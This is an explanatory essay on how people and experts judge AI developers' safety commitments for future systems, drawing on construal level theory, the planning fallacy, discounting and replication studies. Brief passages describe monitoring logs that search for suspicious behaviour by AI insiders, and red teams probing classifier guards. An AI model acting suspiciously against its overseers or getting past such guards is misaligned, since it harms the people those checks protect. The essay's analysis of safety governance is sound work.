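# How people and experts judge safety measures for AI systems that do not yet exist

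## What is judged, who judges it, and what temporal distance means

Companies that build advanced AI systems publish the measures they take against severe risks, such as someone using a model to make biological weapons. Some of these measures are already in place, while others are promises about models that nobody has built yet. Developers, outside experts and the general public judge whether the promises are good enough, and their judgments influence laws, company decisions and trust in the industry.

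The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* lists safeguards already in use and safeguards planned for future models in one table. Anthropic already runs classifier guards, separate programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers, to stop a person with an undergraduate science degree from getting serious help with a chemical or biological weapon. Red teams (people who attack a safeguard to find its weak points) and outsiders who earn bounties for reporting flaws can try to get past these guards today, and Anthropic can count how often they succeed. The table also includes a threshold for models that could replace the company's entire research staff at competitive cost or dramatically accelerate AI progress. For that level, Anthropic plans an "eyes on everything" state, in which it keeps central logs of all critical AI development work and AI systems search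 them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by human or AI insiders. This plan may work very well, but for now outsiders can do little more than read it, and Anthropic adds that it cannot on its own guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

### How developers write promises about future systems

A safety measure is any step to reduce the risk from an AI system, such as a safeguard, a test, a security standard or a pause. A safety commitment is a developer's public statement that it will take such a measure, now or under a stated future condition.

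Many commitments about future systems are if-then commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). If a model has capability X, the developer must have mitigations Y in place, delaying deployment or development if it needs more time. Karnofsky calls X a "tripwire", but the level of ability that triggers a commitment is more commonly called a capability threshold. In his worked example, the threshold is the ability to advise a malicious person so well that he would have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer must then ensure that even determined users reliably fail to get that advice from the model, and must store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) where terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain them. If it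 cannot do both, it should not deploy the model or even keep it. Because tests are imperfect, these duties can start when results suggest that the model is near the threshold, which leaves a buffer.

An if-then commitment usually has no date. Karnofsky counts this as an advantage because people who disagree about when a capability will arrive can agree to the same text. Those who expect it soon can expect the mitigations soon, while those who expect it late or never can expect little beyond some testing. But the missing date complicates the study of judgement, because readers have to supply one from their own AI timeline (a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability). When two people grade the same sentence, one may have in mind a duty one year away and the other a duty twenty years away.

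Developers collect such commitments in frontier safety frameworks, their published policies on severe risks from their most capable models. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar ones. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* focused on safeguards that the company expected to need for models more capable than those it then had. Seventeen months later, it had such a model. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its model Astra met the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which requires stronger safeguards during development and before release. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had said that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). So anyone who judges a distant commitment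 also has to guess whether it will be rewritten before it applies.

Some commitments include an escape clause, which lets the developer relax them if, for example, rivals do not match them. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy had one in a footnote, and Williams and Freund conclude that all of the company's commitments were therefore conditional in principle. Many readers had thought the commitments were firmer. Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewriting in 2026, concedes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it was easy to get the impression that the company was binding itself in advance. The present policy makes the condition explicit. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.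 Common rules would remove much of the reason for such clauses, and in November 2026 OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a starting point for shared safety standards.

### Who judges, and what they can see

Developers are the first to judge their own safety measures, and they have the most information. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The company issues this assessment every three to six months as a Risk Report, which covers the dangers of its models and the mitigations in place. At least 200 employees see the unredacted report.

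Evaluators are people or bodies outside the development team who test models or grade a developer's safety practices. Their view depends on their access. An external reviewer of an Anthropic Risk Report receives it with only the cuts that the law or the company's legal rights require, and Anthropic asks for public comments within 30 days. But the company commits to such a review only when the report covers a model past the automated research threshold and the public version leaves out so much that a reader could not meaningfully assess the conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic briefs on its risk planning, can also ask for a review. Evaluators without this access work from published documents. Williams and Freund object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

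The public can see the redacted report, the company's announcements and the news. Researchers mostly learn what the public thinks through surveys, which may give respondents only a sentence or two about an imagined system.

These groups differ in how much of the evidence they see about a safeguard that is already running, but nobody has evidence from use about a safeguard for a future system. The developer still knows more than the others, but its extra knowledge is about its own intentions, budget and forecasts, and it also gains the most from a favourable judgement.

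### Four questions that surveys and commentators run together

A person who calls a safety measure "good" may be answering any of four questions.

*Is it desirable?* This concerns how good the result would be. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports widespread support for slowdowns and regulation of advanced AI in a nationally representative survey of US adults. Wanting a slowdown is different from expecting one. The researchers asked separately how many years away respondents thought various kinds of advanced AI were.

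A measure can be very desirable but not feasible. Security specialists rate the protection of model weights on a scale from the research organisation RAND, on which Level 4 would guard against theft by state-level adversaries. Williams and Freund report Karnofsky's claim that higher standards, such as Level 5, are not currently possible.

*Would it be sufficient?* Karnofsky gives an example of a measure that could work perfectly and still be insufficient. A developer could train a model to refuse every dangerous request, so that no user can persuade it to comply, but anyone who stole the weights could undo that training. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) asked the public a similar question about testing, namely to what extent it can eliminate flaws in an AI system, prevent break-ins and prevent harm to people. The answers ranged from "not at all" to "to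 a very large extent".

Someone can want a pause, think it practicable, and believe it would be enough, but still not expect it to happen. Anthropic's earlier policy implied that the company would pause if it could not keep risk at an acceptable level. Williams and Freund write that they thought a pause was unlikely even before Anthropic dropped that language.

Surveys can ask such questions separately. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), 119 academic AI experts and 1,100 members of the public gave each statement about AI in ten years' time four ratings, for likelihood, risk, benefit and value. On average, the experts rated the statement that AI "controls what messages we receive" at 65% for likelihood and minus 40% for value, so they thought it likely and bad. A single rating of approval or concern would have captured only one of these judgments.

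### Time and uncertainty

Temporal distance is the time between the moment of judgement and a future event, system or duty. *Moral distance, AI, and the ethics of care* (Villegas-Galaviz and Martin, 2023) uses a related definition from business ethics, how far ahead the consequences of an act lie, and pairs it with the claim that people find it easier to discount the moral weight of more distant consequences. The claim may be right, but the paper's argument is conceptual and includes no measurements of how people judge safety measures. It is better to define temporal distance as a length of time and treat its supposed effect separately.

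The further off an AI system is, the less people tend to know about what it will be able to do. A distant system also has no test results and may never exist. These differences usually increase with the number of years, so their effects on people's judgments are easy to mistake for an effect of time, but they can also vary independently of it.

Anthropic's next model is close in time but highly uncertain. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*, the company has moved the start of pretraining, the first long stage of training, from November 2026 to January 2027, and it may wait longer if its progress on security and alignment is unsatisfactory. Training is only weeks away, but no one can test the model because it does not exist yet. The opposite case is Anthropic's promise to have a third party check about once a year whether it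 has followed its main procedures. The check due in five years is far away, but the task is familiar, so a judge can form a view of it while knowing almost nothing about that year's AI.

If a survey finds that people rate safeguards for present and future systems differently, that difference alone does not show bias. Someone who gives less credit to an untested measure, or to a promise with an escape clause, is using relevant information. To show bias, a researcher would have to hold that information constant and find that the date alone still changes people's judgments, or compare many judgments with what later happened and find that they err in a consistent direction. Equal ratings do not show sound judgment either, because someone who rates an untried promise the same as a safeguard that has survived a year of attacks may have overlooked the difference.

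### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative and do not describe a real policy. Each measure has some chance of being kept, and it reduces risk by some share only if it is kept. The expected reduction is that chance multiplied by that share.

| | Chance of being kept | Cut in risk if kept | Expected cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present measure | 0.9 | 30% | 0.9 × 30% = 27% |
| Future measure | 0.5 | 50% | 0.5 × 50% = 25% |

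The present measure comes out slightly ahead. A judge who considers only the effect if kept compares 50% with 30% and reverses the ranking, because that judge has assessed whether each measure would be sufficient but not whether it would be kept.

A small change in the estimated chance that the future measure will be kept can reverse this ranking. The two measures tie when that chance is 0.54, so a judge who puts it at 0.6 will expect a 30% cut from the future measure and prefer it, without any error in reasoning. The chance is also hard to estimate, because an if-then commitment can fail at two steps. The developer may not declare that a model has crossed the threshold, or may declare it without having the safeguard ready. A 0.7 chance of success at each step gives 0.49 overall. Failure at the first step is a practical worry. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic rewrote its policy partly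 because declaring a threshold crossed triggered burdensome duties, which gave the company an incentive not to declare it.

The table also treats the two risks as equally large. If the future system poses twice the risk of the present one, the future measure removes 0.50 units of risk and the present measure removes 0.27. If the future system also has only a 40% chance of ever existing, the 0.50 falls to 0.20, and the present measure again removes more. Doubt about whether the system will exist therefore enters the calculation separately from doubt about whether the developer will keep its word.

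This calculation does not use the date, so moving the future measure from 2028 to 2033 without changing the other figures leaves its expected cut at 25%. In practice, a person who hears "2033" will probably revise those figures too, and an observer who sees only the final rating cannot tell whether the revision was sensible or a distortion.

Three views compete to explain the ratings that people give:

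- Distance in time makes commitments look better than they prove, because judges attend to what a promised measure would achieve and too little to whether anyone will carry it out (construal level theory, which holds that people think about distant things more abstractly than about near ones, offers one reason).
- Distance makes people neglect future risks, so that they give too little weight to measures against them.
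- The difference between judgements of present and future systems is a reasonable response to uncertainty about the system, the measure and the developer.

A direct test of temporal distance would describe the same AI system and safety measure to two groups and change only the year. No such experiment has come to light. The nearest one, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), varied the safeguards and kept the date fixed. AI researchers and members of the public imagined working at a technology company ten years from now and coming to believe that its largest model had subjective experience. Some read that safeguards were in place to make negative or painful experiences less likely, some read that there were none, and a control group read nothing about safeguards. Answers on a scale from support to opposition differed strongly between the three versions (F(2, 1178) = 81.42, p < .001).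 A few words about safeguards can therefore shift opinion on a future system, but these safeguards protected the AI, whereas most safety commitments protect people from it. *Particip-AI* (2024) did ask lay people about technology at different distances in time, but the technology set five to ten years ahead also had expert-level knowledge and creative problem-solving, so a difference in the answers could come from the date or from the greater capability.

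## Why distant safety commitments may look better than they prove

Without an experiment that changes only the date of a safety commitment, the argument that commitments look better when they are further off has to rely on research into more ordinary decisions, such as which essay to write or how long a thesis will take. That research offers three mechanisms. The way people picture a distant plan, described by construal level theory, could mislead anyone who reads a commitment. The planning fallacy is an error people make when they forecast their own work, so it mainly affects the developer. Hyperbolic discounting, a pattern in how people value delayed costs and rewards, could lead a developer to back out of a sincere promise even after forecasting the work correctly.

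### Why difficulty counts for less at a distance

Suppose a developer announces that in five years it will protect its model weights well enough to stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing them. Most readers will immediately understand the goal and like it, but the work is harder to picture. Staff may lose access to systems they use every day, new hardware has to arrive and work, and research may slow down.

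According to construal level theory, people judging a safety commitment think mostly about its goal while the date is distant and notice the work involved as the date approaches. *Temporal Construal*, Trope and Liberman's 2003 statement of the theory, uses "construal" for the way a person mentally represents an event. A high-level construal keeps only the general features that seem essential, while a low-level construal includes details and context. People usually learn an event's details only shortly before it happens, and they can often put off decisions until then, so they get used to thinking about distant events in general terms. The paper proposes that they keep doing this even when it no longer makes sense, such as when they already have the details and cannot change their decision later.

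A high-level construal of an action concerns why someone would do it, and a low-level construal concerns how. Desirability depends on the result, and feasibility depends on the means. If distance leads people to think in more general terms, they should give more weight to desirability and less to feasibility when they make decisions about the distant future. A commitment with an attractive goal but difficult means will then look best when it is far away.

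Under the theory, distance can also make a plan look worse. An easy plan with a dull purpose should look better when it is near. If the core of an action is bad, distance should make the action look worse. In Trope and Liberman's example, peeking at a neighbour's exam to compare answers sounds worse when it is called "cheating". Distance should make a pause in AI training more appealing to someone who thinks of it as preventing a catastrophe, and less appealing to someone who thinks of it as handing the lead to a rival.

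*The Role of Feasibility and Desirability Considerations in Near and Distant Future* (Liberman and Trope, 1998) reported five studies of these ideas. Study 1 tested whether distance in time makes thought more abstract. Participants imagined doing everyday things either tomorrow or next year and chose between two descriptions of each. "Locking a door", for example, could be "putting a key in the lock" or "securing the house". Those who imagined doing them next year more often chose the description that gave the purpose.

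Studies 2 and 3 examined how people weigh desirability and feasibility in decisions. In one, participants considered a guest lecture with an interesting or uninteresting topic at a convenient or inconvenient time. When the lecture was in the distant future, the topic mattered relatively more and convenience less (also described in Day and Bartels, 2008). The same pattern appeared when participants chose between word processors that were new or old and easy or hard to learn.

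In Study 4, students in an introductory psychology course at Tel Aviv University made real choices about two assignments they had to submit, one they would receive at once and the other nine weeks later. They could choose readings in Hebrew, their native language, or in English, which was harder for them, on topics that were either interesting, such as romantic love, or dull, such as the history of social psychology. Students gave up interest for ease in the immediate assignment and did the opposite in the later one. They had one week for each assignment, so the delay did not give them more time to work.

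This study resembles a safety commitment more than the others, because the students bound themselves to work they then had to do. But the delay was only nine weeks, and the students knew what it was like to read a text in English. A developer knows much less about how hard it will be to secure a model that does not yet exist.

In Study 5, participants planned how many hours they would spend on activities in either the next week or a week one year away. They planned 67.5 hours for the near week and 81.5 for the distant one. In the near week, people who planned more time for academic work tended to plan less for everything else (a correlation of −0.42), but in the distant week this trade-off disappeared (0.09). Participants seem to have planned each distant activity as if it took no time from the others. A developer could make the same mistake by promising better tests, security and monitoring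 for a future model and expecting the same engineers to build all three.

Trope and Liberman extend the argument to probabilities. In a 2002 experiment with Michael Sagristano, they asked people to bid on 20 gambles that would take place either the same day or two months later. Some gambles gave a small chance of a large prize and others a large chance of a small prize, with the same expected value. For example, a 10% chance of $60 and a 90% chance of $6.67 both average $6. People bid most for the likely small prizes when the gambles were the same day, but for the unlikely large prizes when they were two months away. A promised safety measure is also a gamble, on whether the developer will keep its word. A judge who treats distant promises like distant gambles will overrate ambitious promises that are unlikely to be kept.

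Distance may also change how people read a statement made under pressure. Trope and Liberman describe a study in which students read an essay in favour of Israel's withdrawal from Lebanon and predicted what its writer would do. Some learned that the essay gave the writer's own opinion, and others that the writer had been told to argue that side. Students who predicted the writer's behaviour for the next day took the instruction into account, but those who predicted it for a year ahead largely ignored the instruction and expected the writer to support withdrawal either way. A company may write a promise under pressure, perhaps from a regulator or a large customer, and readers who ignore that pressure will trust the promise too much when they predict what the company will do years later.

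### Forecasts of one's own work

People who give feasibility its full weight can still misjudge it. The planning fallacy, for example, is the tendency to underestimate how much time or money one's own project will take, even when similar projects have overrun.

In a classic experiment published in 1994, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their theses. The students expected to need 33.9 days on average and needed 55.5, or 64% more. Only about 30% finished within the time they had predicted. The students also estimated how long the thesis would take if everything went as badly as it possibly could. Their average answer was 48.6 days, still about a week less than they needed.

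Buehler, Griffin and Ross then had participants think aloud while predicting how long their work would take. Participants talked mainly about how the work would go and said little about how long similar work had taken them. People also tended to explain earlier delays in ways that made the delays seem irrelevant to the next project. The optimism disappeared when participants were made to connect their past experience to the new forecast. People who predicted how long someone else would take overestimated the time instead.

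The planning fallacy should distort a developer's estimate of how long a safeguard will take to build more than an outsider's. But outsiders rarely make their own estimates, and if they simply accept the developer's date, their expectations will be just as optimistic.

Trope and Liberman suggest another reason why people keep making optimistic plans after repeated delays. People may know that a task is hard but give that knowledge little weight while the task is distant. If so, telling them more about the difficulty would not help much. A reader could correctly estimate a 50% chance that a developer will keep a promise, yet rate the promise almost as highly as if it were certain to be kept.

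The evidence on organisations is mostly about cost. In 2002 Bent Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl compared the estimated and actual costs of 258 transport projects worth $90 billion. About nine in ten cost more than estimated, and the average overrun was 28%. Software is a closer comparison. In 2011 Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier reported that 1,471 IT projects ran over budget by an average of 27%, but one in six had an overrun of about 200%.

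These figures show that organisations often present plans that look better than they prove, but they are weaker evidence that the planners deceived themselves. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl argued that honest mistakes could not explain their results, because the errors were consistently underestimates and had not shrunk over 70 years. They concluded that promoters deliberately understated costs to get projects approved. But even if estimators are honest and equally likely to guess too high or too low, the chosen projects will overrun on average if funders tend to choose those with the lowest estimates.

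A safeguard under an if-then commitment can also be late even when the work takes exactly as long as planned, because the deadline depends on when a model reaches the capability threshold. The developer therefore has to forecast its models' progress as well as its own work. If it expects a model to reach the threshold in four years, a safeguard that takes three seems to leave a year to spare, but the safeguard will be a year late if a model reaches the threshold in two.

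### How a sincere promise can reverse

Now suppose that the developer's forecasts are perfect. It may still break its promise because of how it compares costs and benefits at different times. People usually value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it. Under hyperbolic discounting the value falls steeply over the first part of the wait and more slowly after that. A common formula for this is:

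V = A / (1 + kD)

Here V is the value now, A is the size of the cost or benefit, D is the delay, and k sets how steeply value falls as the delay grows. With k = 1 per year, a benefit of 10 is worth 5 now if it is one year away and about 3.3 if it is two years away.

Hyperbolic discounting can produce a preference reversal, in which someone prefers one option when both are distant and the other when both are near. In a standard example from Maglio, Trope and Liberman (2012), a person may prefer $5 now to $10 tomorrow, but also prefer $10 in 366 days to $5 in 365 days. The extra day of waiting matters much less to them when it is a year away.

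A pause in AI development can have the same structure, with a loss first and a gain later. In an illustrative case, a developer that pauses loses 6 in year 3 and gains 10 in year 4, and k is 1 per year.

| When the developer decides | Value of the cost | Value of the benefit | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 6 / (1 + 3) = 1.5 | 10 / (1 + 4) = 2.0 | Commit to the pause |
| Year 2 | 6 / (1 + 1) = 3.0 | 10 / (1 + 2) = 3.3 | Keep the commitment |
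| Year 2.5 | 6 / (1 + 0.5) = 4.0 | 10 / (1 + 1.5) = 4.0 | Indifferent |
| Year 3 | 6 / (1 + 0) = 6.0 | 10 / (1 + 1) = 5.0 | Decline the pause |

The developer was sincere when it made the promise and learns nothing new between today and year 3, yet it changes its mind half a year before the pause is due. Seen from today, the extra year between cost and benefit lengthens the wait from three years to four, which lowers the value of the benefit by a fifth. Seen from year 3, that extra year halves the value.

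Under exponential discounting, the developer's preference does not reverse. Each year of delay multiplies value by the same factor, d, so V = A × d^D. The benefit always comes one year after the cost, so the ratio of benefit to cost is (10/6) × d, whether the developer works it out today or in year 3. The pause is worth it at every date if d is above 0.6, and never if d is below 0.6. With d = 0.8, the cost and benefit are worth 3.1 and 4.1 today, and 6 and 8 in year 3, so the developer commits to the pause and carries it out. With d = 0.5, they are worth 0.75 and 0.63 today, and 6 and 5 in year 3, so the developer never commits.

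The reversal also requires a high k. With these costs and benefits, k has to be above two thirds per year, which means that a benefit one year away loses more than 40% of its value. At k = 0.1, the developer in year 3 compares a cost of 6 with a benefit worth 9.1 and goes ahead with the pause. A company that evaluates its investments at ordinary rates of return would not reverse its decision in this example, although a manager who expects to lose the job if a rival releases first might be much more impatient.

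Two findings from research on discounting make the reversal less likely. Trope and Liberman note that people discount large amounts more slowly than small ones, so a pause that prevents something very bad should lose less of its value with delay than a pause with a modest benefit. They also note that people discount losses less steeply than gains. If the developer sees the cost of the pause as a loss and discounts it at k = 0.2, that cost is worth 3.75 today, compared with 2.0 for the benefit, and the developer would never make the promise.

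Hyperbolic discounting and construal level theory both predict that distant promises will lose their appeal, but for different reasons. In several of Trope and Liberman's experiments, the good and bad features of an option arrived at the same time. In one, people chose between a radio with good sound but a poor clock and one with poor sound but a good clock. Sound counted for more when the purchase was distant. A difference in delay cannot explain this shift, because the buyer gets the sound and the clock together.

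### What large replications found

Over the past decade, psychologists have repeated many well-known experiments with larger samples, and construal level theory has done badly. For *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (2025), Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues collected data from 11,775 people through 78 laboratories in 27 countries and regions. They tested distance in time by repeating part of Liberman and Trope's Study 1, in which people choose between descriptions such as "putting a key in the lock" and "securing the house". They tested distance in space, social distance and likelihood with the same kind of questionnaire.

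Calderon and colleagues measured each effect as d, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 is a large one. A positive d means people chose more abstract descriptions for the distant case, as the theory predicts.

| Kind of distance | What the groups imagined | Original effect | Effect in the replication |
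|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Acting tomorrow or next year | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Space | A new home in a nearby or a faraway city | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| Social | A similar or a dissimilar person acting | No single original study | −0.27 |
| Likelihood | Helping a friend who had a 95% or a 5% chance of moving | No single original study | 0.03 |

Of the four effects, only the one for time was in the predicted direction and statistically distinguishable from zero, and then only barely (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.16). The 2,941 participants in that test chose, on average, 9.41 abstract descriptions out of 19 for next year and 9.09 for tomorrow. When Calderon and colleagues excluded participants who failed a comprehension question, the interval included zero. The original study had only 32 participants, but reliably detecting an effect of 0.08 would require nearly 5,000.

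The effect for social distance was the opposite of what the theory predicted, but the questionnaire may explain this. The abstract descriptions tended to sound nicer than the concrete ones, and people may have wanted to describe someone similar to themselves favorably. Once Calderon and colleagues adjusted for how pleasant the descriptions sounded, the effect was practically zero. The same adjustment made the results for time fit the theory better. When the two descriptions were equally pleasant, the odds of choosing the abstract one were about 25% higher for next year than for tomorrow.

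Sánchez, Coleman and Ledgerwood, in *Does temporal distance influence abstraction?*, found a somewhat larger effect in a preregistered study, one whose analysis plan was published before the data were collected. They asked students at the University of California, Davis to spend a minute imagining their life either one day or one year later, and to enter the exact date. Among the 485 students whose data they kept, the distant group chose an average of 13.88 abstract descriptions out of 25 and the near group chose 12.60 (d = 0.28). The plausible range was wide, from about 0.10 to 0.46, and overlaps with the range in the multilab study. Sánchez and colleagues also list an unpublished 2009 experiment with 897 people in which the effect went the other way (−0.18).

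Perhaps the minute of imagining caused the difference. A survey respondent who reads a single sentence about a safeguard "in 2033" doesn't spend a minute imagining it, so the smaller estimate from the multilab study is probably the better guide to surveys. We can't learn much from either experiment about evaluators who spend days with a developer's framework.

The wider literature also looks weak. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025) repeated 20 randomly selected published studies with samples 2.5 times as large, and 19 failed to replicate. Calderon and colleagues also cite Maier and colleagues' reanalysis of older experiments, which found an average effect on abstraction close to zero after adjusting for journals' tendency to publish positive results. Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* objects that the statistical method pulls estimates towards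 zero, so a result near zero is not by itself evidence of no effect. The objection is reasonable, but it does not apply to the multilab study, which used new data.

Some evidence suggests that uncertainty, as well as distance in time, makes the future seem abstract. In *Association between abstraction level and time* (Bausenhart, Ulrich and Kaup, 2023), participants sorted words by pressing keys. They were faster when words about the future shared a key with abstract nouns and words about the present shared a key with concrete ones. The association was largely absent for words about the past. An event last year can be as distant as one next year, but people know how it turned out. The paper therefore suggests that the uncertainty of the future may add to the effect. If so, a developer might make a distant commitment seem more concrete by publishing test results or a detailed plan, without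 bringing the date forward.

### The claim that still needs a replication

Most of these replications test whether distance makes people think more abstractly, but the claim about safety commitments is that distance makes people give more weight to desirability and less to feasibility. Trope and Liberman think abstraction causes this shift, but either can occur without the other. People might think about a distant safeguard in general terms and still worry about whether it will work. They might also neglect its difficulty for a simpler reason, such as not expecting to do the work themselves.

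Calderon and colleagues deliberately did not study the effects of abstraction on behaviour or count ratings of feasibility and desirability as a direct measure of abstraction. Their result therefore weakens the proposed explanation for the Tel Aviv students' choices, but it does not show that students elsewhere would choose differently.

Attempts to repeat those choices are hard to find. *The role of feasibility and desirability considerations in near and distant future*, FORRT's entry on the 1998 paper in an online atlas of replications, lists only the multilab study, which repeated Study 1. Blessmann, Helfers and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Feasibility and Desirability Considerations in Near and Distant Future*, set out to repeat the study of course assignments, but do not seem to have published a result. If their result matched Liberman and Trope's, it would be more useful for judging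 safety commitments than another test with door locks.

In the most relevant failed replication, *Distance from a distance*, Trautmann (2019) asked 174 students to choose between a 15% chance of €180 and a 45% chance of €60, some for themselves and others as advice to an acquaintance in a distant town. In an earlier New York experiment, 40% of participants had chosen the unlikely large prize when the lottery took place far away and 17% when it took place nearby. Trautmann found almost no difference, with 25% choosing it for the distant acquaintance and 28% for themselves. He varied social and spatial distance but not the date, so he did not test whether people bid differently on gambles two months away. But his result makes it risky to assume that one kind of distance works like another.

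Trautmann also complains that the theory is too loosely specified to give precise predictions, and safety commitments illustrate the problem. A promise about a future model is distant in time, may never apply, and for most readers concerns a company they have no connection to. The theory has no rule for how much each kind of distance should count. *Desirability or Feasibility* (2012) proposes that people who decide for others focus more on desirability than people who decide for themselves. If that is correct, outsiders might overrate an attractive safeguard even when it is due next week, because somebody else has to build it.

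Related work on moral judgement gives little support for an effect of time. In 2014, Žeželj and Jokić repeated experiments on how people judge good and bad acts and found no systematic effect of temporal distance, according to FORRT's *Judging near and distant virtue and vice*. Experiments on AI timelines do not settle the matter, because they measure how people see the risk, not how they weigh a promise's goal against its difficulty. The shift from feasibility to desirability is still plausible, but the evidence comes mainly from the researchers who proposed it, and nobody has shown it for AI safety measures.

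### A company is not a person

All three mechanisms come from research on individuals, but most safety commitments are made by companies. The staff who carry out a commitment may not be the ones who wrote it. By the time it comes due, the company may have a new chief executive, less money or a stronger rival. It may then abandon the commitment because its circumstances changed, even if it made the commitment without bias.

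A change to the pause example shows this. The exponential discounter with d = 0.8 carries out the pause if the costs and benefits stay the same. Suppose that a rival builds a similar model before year 3, so that a pause by one company now brings a benefit of 7 instead of 10. The developer compares a cost of 6 with a discounted benefit of 5.6 and decides not to pause. An outsider sees a developer break its promise, as in the hyperbolic case, and cannot tell from that alone which explanation is right.

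But some changes in circumstances are predictable. A developer that includes an escape clause about its rivals has already thought about competition. If readers ignore the clause and rate the promise as though it were unconditional, they are neglecting feasibility, and a later change in the market does not excuse that. The objection is much stronger when neither the developer nor its readers could reasonably have expected the change.

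Companies can also protect themselves from some of these errors. Keeping records of how long earlier safeguards took and having someone outside the project make the forecast should help with the planning fallacy. But companies have a motive for optimism that the thesis students lacked. A company can benefit from an attractive promise as soon as it makes one, while the costs come later and may fall to other managers. As with Flyvbjerg's transport projects, the announcement can be too optimistic even if the people behind it know the real cost.

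A better test would compare near and distant commitments that the same company made at the same time, and check whether the distant ones failed more often after allowing for changes nobody could have predicted. Anthropic's account of its near and distant security goals makes roughly this comparison, though it covers only Anthropic and was written by Anthropic.

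## Whether people neglect distant AI risks, and whether nearer dates change their minds

People can overrate a distant safety plan and still care too little about the danger it is meant to prevent. Construal level theory concerns the first judgment, and the neglect view concerns the second. If people give a harm less weight because it is decades away, they will see little reason to pay for protection or accept restrictions today, even when the protection is good.

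If the neglect view is right and people discount future harms hyperbolically, those who expect a danger soon should worry most about it and support the strongest measures. With an illustrative discount rate k of 0.1 per year, a harm of size 100 weighs about 83 for someone in 2024 if it arrives in 2026, 63 if it arrives in 2030 and 22 if it arrives in 2060. Other positive values of k change these weights, but the nearer harm always weighs more. The obvious strategy for campaigners who accept this view is to convince the public that the danger is close.

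### Climate change

Much of the research on distance and risk concerns climate change. In *Climate change risk perception in the USA*, Fletcher, Higham and Longnecker (2021) point out that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change often refers to the years 2050 or 2100, which could make climate change seem like a problem for later. They cite surveys from Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States that found a link between when people expect climate change to affect an area and how concerned they are.

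This fits the neglect view, but worry may also lead people to read more about the climate and conclude that its effects are near. Their politics may also influence both answers. An Israeli study that Fletcher and colleagues cite comes closer to showing neglect. Its participants found climate change less threatening because it seemed distant, however concerned they were about it. People can apparently consider a distant risk serious and still rank it behind more immediate ones.

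People may neglect distant AI risks partly because they struggle to picture distant years. The further ahead they look, the longer they take to form a picture and the less clear it is. People also imagine good futures more easily than bad ones. In experiments by Newby-Clark and Ross, students took longer to imagine negative futures and thought them less likely.

Faith in technology may have a similar effect. In a 2016 Pew poll of 1,534 American adults, 55% thought that new technology would probably or definitely solve most of the problems caused by climate change within 50 years. Someone who expects researchers to make AI safe by 2060 may likewise see little need for measures now. This differs from neglect because that person has considered the future, though their forecast may be too optimistic.

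Findings on discounting conflict, so they don't settle how much we should expect people to neglect distant risks. Trope and Liberman noted that people discount losses more slowly than gains, which should make them less likely to neglect distant disasters. But Fletcher and colleagues cite work by Shelley in which people discounted distant losses at a higher rate than distant gains.

Fletcher and colleagues' own survey went against the view that people neglect distant risks. In October 2016 they asked 1,071 Americans how clearly they could imagine the year 2050. They expected people who found this difficult, or who were optimistic about the future, to be less concerned about climate change. However, gender, environmental beliefs and optimism about technology all predicted concern better than general optimism or the ability to picture 2050. Most respondents (74%) also said they were concerned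 about climate change, and as a group they ranked it second among seven global threats, behind terrorism.

The survey used a single question to measure the ability to picture 2050, and people who cannot picture that year may still believe that climate change is already happening. Fletcher and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which 67% of Americans agreed that it was already happening, while 42% thought it would have little or no effect on them personally. Climate change may feel distant to many people because they expect it to happen to somebody else, and a nearer date would not change that expectation.

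### Future generations and distant workplaces

US adults in a 2023 survey agreed more strongly that AI may harm future generations than that it may harm them personally. We would expect the opposite if people neglected AI risks simply because they lie in the future. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed the survey, which ran from May to July with a nationally representative sample of 1,099 people. Respondents rated their agreement with statements from 1 to 7. The statement that robots or AIs may harm future generations averaged 5.07, compared with 4.94 for harm to people in the USA and 4.39 for harm to the respondent personally. Agreement that AI is likely to cause human extinction was lower, averaging 3.86.

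So Americans expect AI to harm people in the future, but the question measured only their expectations. Someone can agree that AI may harm their grandchildren and still refuse to give up anything to prevent it. Respondents could also rate the harm to future generations above the harm to themselves while discounting future harm considerably, because future generations will include far more people and live with more capable systems.

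Neglect inside companies could do more damage than neglect among the public, because company staff decide how much to spend on safety. *Out of Sight, Out of Mind* (Affinito, Hofmann and Keeney, 2025) starts from investigations of organisational failures in which key employees had often given safety less priority and fewer resources over time. These employees were frequently far from the harm, either because they worked miles from the site or because their decisions would have no effect for months or years.

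Affinito and colleagues propose that employees who think abstractly about their workplace see less potential for harm there, and are therefore less likely to regard reducing the risk as an ethical obligation. Six studies supported the idea, including a survey of aviation employees, field experiments with offshore drilling employees and health care workers, and a preregistered experiment with nurses.

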